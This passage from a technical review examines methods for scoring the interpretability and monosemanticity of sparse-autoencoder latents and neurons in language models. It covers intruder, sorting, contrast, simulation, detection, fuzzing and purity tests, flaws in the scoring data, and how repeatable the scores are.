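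Weak firings still carry some meaning. In the ordinary intruder test, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest decile of firings than for the strongest, but it was still well above chance. For the latents with the highest overall scores, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest decile.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why a latent becomes less specific as its activation weakens. Activation strength may reflect the network's confidence that a concept is present. Or the latent may fire strongly for central cases and weakly for related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to do for other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have separated two features imperfectly, or features that are not at right angles may interfere inside the network itself. The researchers' description of the latent may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in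 weaker examples. Their transit latent fires weakly on assembly instructions about which through-hole to use for which part, which suggests a broader idea of passing through something. Only imperfect separation and interference would be evidence against a single meaning.

Researchers disagree about how much weak activations should count. Templeton and colleagues worry little about the weakest, because the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reply, argues that naming latents after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". According to this reply, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

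Both points can be true of the same latent, since its weak firings may far outnumber its strong ones but have far less influence on the output. The result then depends heavily on how a researcher divides the activation range. Suppose a latent fires 10,000 times, and only the 1,000 firings above one eleventh of its maximum share a concept. With 11 intervals of equal width, as in the study by Bricken and colleagues, ten of the 11 (91%) look coherent. With deciles, which hold equal numbers of firings, only one of the ten does. An evaluator who wants to know what a typical firing means should use deciles and report the result for each. One who cares mainly about effects on the output has a reason to give strong firings more weight, but should say so.

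### Sorting and contrast tests

Anthropic introduced two more tests of this kind in August 2024. In the sorting test, the researchers pick two latents at random and show a Claude model the texts that activate each one most strongly. They then show the model a new text that activates only one of the two latents and ask which one. The test measures whether a latent's other firings resemble its strongest ones.

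For the contrast test, Claude writes pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or planned obsolescence, and the other doesn't. The researchers find the latents that fire on only one sentence in a pair. They then show Claude texts that usually activate such a latent and ask which of the two sentences activated it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests.

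Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to transcoders in *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*. They mainly used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained these with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both scores rose with dictionary size, but the larger dictionaries were also trained for longer, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than transcoders trained on each layer separately, and both kinds scored much higher than neurons, even after the researchers had set the neurons' weaker activations to zero.

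The improvement with size is also weak evidence that larger, longer-trained dictionaries have latents closer to having one meaning, because of how Anthropic chose the tests. In 2024 its researchers started with many candidate metrics and kept three that tracked the SAE's loss as they varied the dictionary size and the length of training, since they already believed that a lower loss meant better latents. Metrics chosen this way tend to favour larger, longer-trained dictionaries. The comparison with neurons does not have this problem, because the researchers did not use neurons to select the metrics.

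The tests are also coarse. Anthropic found with them that several newer SAE designs beat the standard one, but doubted that the scores could distinguish the newer designs from one another. One of the newer designs, which used the sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations, no longer produced the surplus of uninterpretable dense latents that Anthropic had reported earlier.

Sorting texts between two random latents is easy because latents drawn from a dictionary of millions are rarely about similar things. If one latent's examples are about sport and the other's are in Korean, a judge can place a text about tennis without knowing which sports the first latent responds to. A latent with two meanings can also pass if its strongest examples include both. Given a new Korean text, a judge would still choose a latent for Korean and HTTP requests over one for sport. Average scores can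 therefore be high even if a good number of latents are mixed. Ameisen and colleagues describe some mixed latents, mostly in early layers, including one that fires on the token "rhythm", on Michael Jordan and on several other unrelated things.

Sorting texts between closely related latents would be a harder test. Anthropic noticed that SAEs contain clusters of latents that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. If a judge can't sort texts between two latents in a cluster, either the boundary between them is arbitrary or the judge can't see what the boundary depends on.

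### Look-alike meanings and missing firings

A judge who sees only examples can merge two meanings that the network treats differently. Bricken and colleagues mention the word "die", which is an article in German and usually a verb in English. If a latent fired on the word in both languages, a judge would see the same highlighted word in every extract and find the intruder easily. Whether the latent has one meaning or two depends on whether the network treats both uses the same way, which the extracts don't show.

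Judges can also make the opposite error and miss a pattern that is there. One latent in the study by Bricken and colleagues fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on adjectives such as "special". These inputs look like a loose collection of words until an analyst sees that the latent promotes words that continue a mathematical noun phrase, such as "denominator". A judge who sees four short extracts and no output effects might well miss that. Paulo and Belrose at first called latents that score at chance "clearly uninterpretable". In the published version they call them probably uninterpretable "just by looking at activating contexts", which more fairly describes what the test can show.

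*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) goes further, arguing that many of the usual criteria either give inconclusive evidence of a single meaning or measure how well people can understand a unit. It defines a unit as monosemantic if the unit corresponds to a single variable that plays a causal part in the model's computation, and breaking it down further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Under this definition, examples alone can't establish monosemanticity, however well the judge does, because the judge never sees the computation. On the shared-concept reading, a good score is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead, as the latent for Korean and HTTP requests shows.

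The other gap is texts that should activate a latent but don't. The intruder test takes its intruder from texts that activate other latents, and nearly all of those texts are unrelated to the latent being tested. The month latent would therefore score close to 100% even though it misses 70% of the months, just as its description scored well against random tokens.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity. Measuring it properly requires texts about the concept that nobody chose with the latent in mind. The latent may also represent something narrower than its description, in which case it should not activate on some of those texts. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every one. That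 is good evidence that the latent is not tied to English, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is about the easiest test of sensitivity.

The contrast test addresses the problem more directly. Anthropic designed it after finding that latents often fired on one prompt but not on another that fitted their interpretation equally well. A "flower" latent, for example, might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not another. If both sentences in a pair mention flowers, the latent's usual examples give the judge no reason to prefer either, and accuracy falls towards 50%. But the test detects a gap only if the generated sentences happen to cover it, and a low score could mean either that the latent misses some cases that fit its interpretation or that the judge has misread what it represents.

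A researcher could make the intruder test stricter by choosing intruders that match the latent's apparent concept but don't activate it. However, finding such intruders requires a written description of the concept, which Paulo and Belrose designed the test to avoid.

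## Scoring by language model: explanation, simulation, detection and fuzzing

A written description lets researchers test a unit on texts other than those chosen for activating it. A dictionary with millions of latents would take too long to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a unit and describes what they have in common. Another, the scorer, uses only that description to predict when the unit fires. The accuracy of those predictions is the unit's score. Of the four readings of "monosemantic", this method tests the predictive-description reading most directly.

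### Predicting every activation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe and score all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an account of the method, which runs roughly as follows for each neuron:

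1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and ten excerpts without their activations, and have it predict the activation on every token. Five of the ten come from the neuron's strongest excerpts and five are random.
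4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The prediction in step 3 is called simulation. The score is a correlation over all the tokens of all ten excerpts, pooled together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here *a*ₛₜ is the real activation on token *t* of excerpt *s*, *â*ₛₜ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations. Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the predictions don't have to match the usual size of the neuron's activations.

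Bills and colleagues also tried replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the network's output changed. They considered this the better test, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

Most neurons scored poorly. In its summary of the study, OpenAI suggests that a short description might fail because the neuron represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has several meanings. The researchers also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could describe well. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons, an early sign that other units might be easier to describe than neurons.

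### Yes-or-no predictions

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must predict a number for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI tried two tests that need less compute, detection and fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, then built them into a pipeline for SAE latents. They argue that because a latent is inactive on so much text, predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly.

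The researchers gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 extracts of 32 tokens that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. To compare settings, they scored each description on 100 extracts that activate the latent, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 that do not.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and an extract, and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the extract. In fuzzing, some of the extract's tokens carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy for both:

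$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{positive}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{negative}]\Big)$$

In detection, the positives are the activating extracts and the negatives are the silent ones. In fuzzing, the positives are extracts with the right tokens marked. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% regardless of the number of positives and negatives. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating and 20 silent texts per latent, so a scorer that labeled every text as activating would have had an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

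Detection and fuzzing catch different faults. A description that names the right tokens but omits the context in which the feature fires on them can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Fuzzing did not work as intended at first. EleutherAI reported that its scorer "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked texts, even though the marks were on random tokens.

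Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Detection and fuzzing also agree with people about as well as simulation does. When human raters judged how well 81 descriptions fitted individual texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The raters did not judge whether the latents had a single meaning.

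The description depends on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest firings were short and specific but missed many of the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range covered more firings but sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful. Using only a latent's strongest firings for both explanation and scoring hides the description's failure on weaker firings and inflates its score.

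Studies that use these scores often test only a small sample of latents. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) scored 64 latents per SAE, with one Gemini model as both explainer and scorer. If 80% of 64 random latents pass a test, the standard error on that share is five percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two such SAEs could easily be due to chance.

Balanced accuracy can also be very high when most of the predicted firings are wrong. Suppose a latent fires in one extract out of 10,000, and a scorer using its description predicts firing in 96% of the activating extracts and 2% of the silent ones. The balanced accuracy is 97%. But in a million extracts, the scorer would correctly pick out 96 of the 100 that activate the latent and wrongly pick out about 20,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its predicted firings would be right. A test with 100 silent extracts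 would include only two of these false positives on average.

### Plain accuracy on fourteen texts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs, adapted detection but report plain accuracy. Their scorer sees 14 texts per latent: two with the strongest activations, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten drawn at random. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score out as the share of correct answers, which for 14 texts is

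$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{yes}} + N_{\text{no}}}{14}$$

Here *N*_yes counts the activating texts to which the scorer says "yes", and *N*_no counts the silent texts to which it says "no".

If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, a scorer that answers "no" for all 14 texts is right on ten of them, or about 71%, though its balanced accuracy is 50%. A completely wrong description can get the same 71% if it describes something that appears in none of the texts, because the scorer will then answer "no" every time. A description that leads the scorer to only half of the activating texts, with no false alarms, gets 12 out of 14 on SAEBench, or 86%.

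The assumption about the random texts is reasonable for most latents. The benchmark uses windows of 21 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of firing anywhere in ten such windows. The assumption fails for dense latents. If a latent fires on a tenth of all tokens, and the firings are independent, about 89% of random windows will contain at least one. A scorer that always answers "yes" would then be right about 92% of the time. A vague description such as "punctuation and common words" might well lead a scorer to do this, so a dense latent could get one of the highest scores in the dictionary even if no one has worked out what it means.

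An average SAEBench score of 80% is therefore much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 80%, and a threshold is ambiguous unless the metric is specified. Comparisons between SAEs are less affected, because any two with few dense latents have about the same floor. Even then, a higher score may not mean that an SAE is better for other uses. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found only a weak relation between this score and how well the latents could steer a model's output (a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30).

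### Descriptions with an "or" in them

A more basic problem is that detection and fuzzing scores measure how easy a unit is to describe, not whether it has a single meaning. This would be true even with perfect test texts and a perfect scorer. For example, if a vision neuron fires on cat faces and car fronts, and the two have nothing in common, not even the V shape that Cammarata proposed, then the neuron has two meanings. It still gets a perfect score on both tests, because the description "cat faces or car fronts" predicts every firing.

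Leaving out one of the meanings may not lower the score much either. If the explainer mentions only cat faces, and cars make up half the activating images, the scorer finds half the positives and rejects all the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. If cars make up a tenth, the balanced accuracy is 95%. An evaluator would then see a simple description with no "or" in it and a score high enough to pass almost any threshold.

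Some researchers accept this by definition. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows a unit to encode several entirely unrelated topics, as long as its description covers all of them. That standard is sensible for judging descriptions, but a unit that meets it may not be monosemantic on the shared-concept reading.

Better explainers may make the problem worse. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which an agent proposes, tests and refines a description. For a unit with two meanings, the easiest way to improve the score is to add the second meaning to the description. Scores could therefore rise from one year to the next because explainers have become more thorough, even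 if the units have not changed.

Penalising long descriptions could misjudge units, because length depends on the explainer's style as well as on the unit. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore length and want to take it into account in future. In their illustration of the pipeline, a latent fires on phrases such as "circle back", "retreat" and "go back to". The explainer describes it in 20 words, using "or" three times, although "going back" would cover most of that description. A length penalty would lower this latent's score, even though it plausibly has one meaning, and would hardly affect the neuron for cat faces or car fronts.

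Splitting the description at the "or" and scoring each half doesn't show whether the feature is monosemantic. A detector for colour words can also be split into "red or orange" and "every other colour", and each half would predict only some of its firings. Someone still has to judge whether the halves belong together, which is the judgement the automated score was supposed to replace.

### High scores that fail stricter tests

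A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues re-examined the best results from Bills and colleagues. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron description. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fired on them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those phrases fit the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

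On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the sentences that fit its description (the precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the description (the recall). One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the right ones, so the descriptions were informative, but far less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

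Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. The original score would reveal the error only if one of the five random excerpts contained "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, and the rest of the time the description can get a perfect score. The same weakness lets "names of months" pass when the silent tokens are random.

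Huang and colleagues judge the original claim somewhat harshly. OpenAI said only that these descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, so both findings can be correct. But using a score of 0.8 as evidence that a neuron has one meaning requires the stricter test, in which half of the activating phrases fell outside the description.

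Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions imply. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the values of chosen neurons with those from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant tokens did much better, so the difficulty of the test alone doesn't explain the poor result. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

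Vague wording is another reason to distrust the scores. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks, so each scorer has to decide. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a more formal language, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) later took up the idea of a structured language. That can make a description less ambiguous, but a precise description can still join several concepts with "or".

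### Getting the answer without the description

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all depend on the scorer needing the description to do well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) shows that the test data often reveal the answer without it. The study covers several public pipelines, and its main example is a set of fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish SAE latents with descriptions and scores.

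Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for them, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each latent had 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. The pipeline had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the ninth token, the centre. In activating texts, the pipeline marks the strongly activating tokens, which almost always include the centre. In non-activating texts, it marks randomly chosen positions, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed for each text, so the marks land in the same places every time and almost never on the centre.

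Answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without reading the description or the text, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which read both, reached 0.838. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 in silent texts and 1.9 in activating texts, and reaches 0.969.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If that inference is wrong, the marks on the silent texts could be in different places. If their positions are drawn at random instead, about a fifth of the silent texts have a marked centre, and the centre rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule then beats the models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its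 0.969 is more reliable.

Other pipelines have different cues:

| Test data | Cue | Rule that ignores the description | Model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current library | Token 24 always marked in silent texts | 0.978 | none stored |
| OpenAI's neuron data | Strongest texts listed first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

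The first three rows give balanced accuracy in fuzzing, and the last gives the pooled correlation in simulation. The Gemma row covers only 12 latents. Chen also found that in EleutherAI's library, the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test texts for each latent. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so the rules about marks don't apply to it.

OpenAI's data raise a further issue about simulation. Because they mix a neuron's strongest texts with random ones, a scorer can do well just by telling which texts are active overall, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen splits the pooled correlation to show this:

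$$r = \rho_1\sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat{b})} + \rho_2\sqrt{b\,\hat{b}}$$

Here ρ₁ is the correlation within texts, and ρ₂ is the correlation between the texts' average activations. *b* is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and *b̂* is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each text's true average on every token in that text scores exactly √*b*. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, this method scored 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. The true averages aren't available to a real scorer, but Chen's simpler rule scored 0.227 by predicting activity on the first five texts and none on the rest. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used that rule, and Chen chose the rule only after looking at the data.

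Language models don't necessarily use a shortcut just because it exists. On the first 50 latents, only 16 fuzzing texts per scorer had a centre mark that suggested the wrong answer. The models rarely followed the mark in these texts, which is reassuring, but the sample is tiny. The models scored higher on latents where counting marks worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so it is still unclear whether they use the number of marks as a cue.

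Chen also tested whether the centring changes which latents look best, and did not find that it does. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers, simulated 49 latents on the Neuronpedia texts and again on natural text without the centring. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The Neuronpedia scores also correlated, but less closely, at 0.512, with the scores obtained by always predicting the centre token. Under a rule Chen set in advance, this counts as a confound with no demonstrated harm to the rankings. With only 49 latents and one scorer, the test could have missed a moderate change in the rankings.

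The scores' absolute values are less trustworthy than their order. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the Neuronpedia texts to 0.331 on natural text, with drops for 44 of the 49 latents. The natural set also had longer texts and more random ones, so the centring may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a latent could pass a threshold such as 0.4 on one set and fail it on the other.

The natural texts also provide the study's best evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate and that scorers can use them. Chen cut 64-token windows at random offsets, so a latent's peak could be anywhere in the window. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. The best rule based only on position scored 0.015. Most of the 0.331 came from picking the right tokens within a text. An open model with 8 billion parameters showed the same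 pattern, scoring 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description. In fuzzing, giving the marks the same distribution on positives and negatives would also remove the cue. Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + *D*), where *D* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Matching the distributions therefore limits every such rule to 0.5. Chen did not build or test a set with matched marks. Until someone does, a fuzzing score of 0.84 on data like Neuronpedia's is weak evidence about a latent unless the same scorer does much worse with a shuffled description.

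### Harder negatives, purity and output effects

EleutherAI proposed a partial remedy for descriptions that are too broad, which is to test them on texts where the latent is silent but a neighbour (a latent with a similar decoder direction) fires. In its example, a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" passes against random texts, which rarely contain the word, but should fail against texts from a latent for other uses of "stop". The first version of this test didn't properly account for latents that fire together, so EleutherAI left the results in an appendix.

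Another way to find such errors is to have a language model write new texts from the description and see whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI did this for 300 descriptions, with ten texts each, and a significant fraction of the descriptions failed to produce activating texts. Some failures may be due to poor writing by the model, but this test doesn't depend on a rare counterexample appearing in a random sample.

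Puri and colleagues address the opposite error, a description that covers only some of what a unit fires on. A language model rates natural texts as clearly expressing the described concept, partly expressing it or not expressing it, and the researchers discard the middle group. They then rank the remaining texts by activation and compute a purity score, which is the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

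At each cut-off *j* in the ranking, *p*ⱼ is the share of texts above the cut-off that express the concept, and *r*ⱼ is the share of all the concept's texts that rank above it. If cats and cars are equally common among the cat-and-car neuron's strongest images, the description "cat faces" has a purity of about 0.5, which is a much clearer warning than a balanced accuracy of 75%.

Puri and colleagues compared purity with simulation scores on neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had slightly worse purity than the average neuron. They attribute this to the explainer, which other researchers had trained to write descriptions that do well in simulation. Simulation scores therefore did not help find neurons that respond to only one thing. High purity alone doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing either, since a unit accurately described as "cat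 faces or car fronts" would have a purity of 1. Low purity shows that the unit fires on something outside its description, but someone still has to check what that is.

Neither remedy helps with a latent whose meaning lies in its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. An evaluator who relied on that score would probably judge the latent uninterpretable, although it may have a single clear effect.

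In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the explainer information about a unit's outputs, such as the tokens it makes more likely, as well as its inputs. They tested each description on both. For inputs, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For outputs, a judge read three sets of texts, one produced while the researchers amplified the described unit and two while they amplified random units, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

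Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions based on both did best overall. The input test is lenient, because a description passes even if the difference in activation is tiny, but the output test has a clear baseline of one in three.

Combined descriptions also make the "or" harder to interpret. One unit in the study fires mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret these as one meaning, the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though they can look like two unrelated meanings when listed side by side.

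## Repeating the measurement: how far scores depend on text, samples and models

A latent's score depends on the sample of texts, the explainer and the scorer, so a researcher who computes it only once can't tell how much of it is due to the latent and how much to those choices. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. For one latent, the explainer saw five different samples of activating texts and gave almost the same description each time, algebraic equations and variable assignments. The latent's detection score was 0.650 in all five runs, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

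### What the study varied

The researchers used SAEs on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed to score about 250 latents per experiment on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. They varied four parts of the pipeline:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the training text for the SAEs), the web corpus C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
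- **Draw:** five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that activate the latent most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.

For comparison, they also scored three types of SAE with the same pipeline: a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty; a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens; and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

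The tests were small. In detection, the scorer gave yes-or-no answers on about ten texts that activated the feature and ten that didn't, so one text could change the score by 0.05. In simulation, the scorer was prompted for one number per text, rather than one per token as in OpenAI's original method, so each correlation was computed from few numbers.

### How much of a score belongs to the latent

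The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between latents, and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. An ICC of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time. At 0, a latent's score on one run doesn't help to predict how it will compare with other latents on the next. By a common convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. The results were as follows, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

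| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Detection and simulation scores stay largely consistent when the description is reworded, and detection scores also do when the explainer changes. Scores are much less consistent when the texts change, with a poor intraclass correlation (ICC) in every case, even though the draws of text come from the same corpus and differ only by chance.

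Fuzzing is the only score that even rewording makes unstable, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But its averages in this study were only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little signal for a second run to reproduce. Fuzzing scores might be more repeatable in a pipeline where fuzzing works better.

A low ICC can occur even when scores vary little between draws. On Pythia-160M, the detection scores in a single draw had a standard deviation of about 0.055 across latents. With an ICC of 0.178, stable differences between latents account for a standard deviation of only about 0.02, while noise accounts for about 0.05, or one text in 20. Detection is therefore fairly precise for each latent, but the latents differ from one another by less than its error.

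Random choice of texts would be enough to produce that much noise. If a scorer recognises a quarter of a latent's activating texts and produces no false positives, its expected score is 0.625. With ten activating texts, the standard deviation from chance alone is 0.068.

In practice, the variation between draws makes rankings of latents unreliable. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one latent in common with the top ten in another, on either model, and simulation was no better. When the same descriptions were reworded, about nine of the ten stayed the same. The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across all five draws, so a stable average doesn't show that the ranking is stable. An analyst who picked out the "most interpretable" latents for further study would get a nearly new list with each draw.

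Similar descriptions don't mean the scores are stable either. On Pythia-160M, the descriptions from different draws were almost as alike as those in the algebra example, with an average cosine similarity of 0.892 between their embeddings.

### How many draws would be enough

Averaging a latent's score over several draws cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, from the theory of psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average over *m* draws when a single draw has reliability *r*:

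$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Setting the reliability *R*ₘ to 0.75 and solving for the number of draws gives *m* = 3(1 − *r*)/*r*. For detection, this is about 14 draws on Pythia-160M, where *r* is 0.178, and about 40 on Apertus-8B, where *r* is 0.071. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ICCs correspond to between 10 and 21 draws on Pythia-160M, and between 20 and 212 on Apertus-8B. Averaging the study's five draws would give reliabilities of about 0.52 on Pythia-160M and 0.28 on Apertus-8B.

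If *r* is zero, *R*ₘ is zero for every *m*. Averaging more draws then only brings the latents' scores closer to the same value, so no number of draws can separate the latents.

The formula assumes that each draw measures the same thing with the same amount of independent noise. This is a fair approximation for detection, but fourteen draws of ten texts must repeat some texts when the pool holds only 100. The average therefore approaches the latent's score for its 100 strongest texts, and assessing its weaker firings requires a wider pool.

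The assumption that scores vary independently across latents fails for simulation and purity. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. With more than 200 latents, independent variation would change such an average by only about 0.02. The five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B, where averages ranged from 0.459 to −0.128. Purity varied similarly, from 0.302 to 0.623 on Pythia-160M. Something that affected all latents must have changed between draws, perhaps because the code used the same random seeds for every latent.

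This also distorts the ICC, because Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version for draws, which counts a shift shared by every latent as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call that version "invalid and misleading" when repeated measurements differ systematically. Removing the shift, using the study's reported means and standard deviations, raises the simulation ICC to roughly 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. Simulation is therefore not quite as unreliable as the negative values suggest, but reaching 0.75 would still take more than 20 draws on Pythia-160M and about 70 on Apertus-8B.

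### When a new corpus changes the score

Differences in scores between corpora are harder to interpret than differences between samples from the same corpus. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a latent that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may be specific to a kind of text that Wikipedia lacks. In that case the difference reflects a real property of the latent, and a low ICC doesn't show that the score is unreliable.

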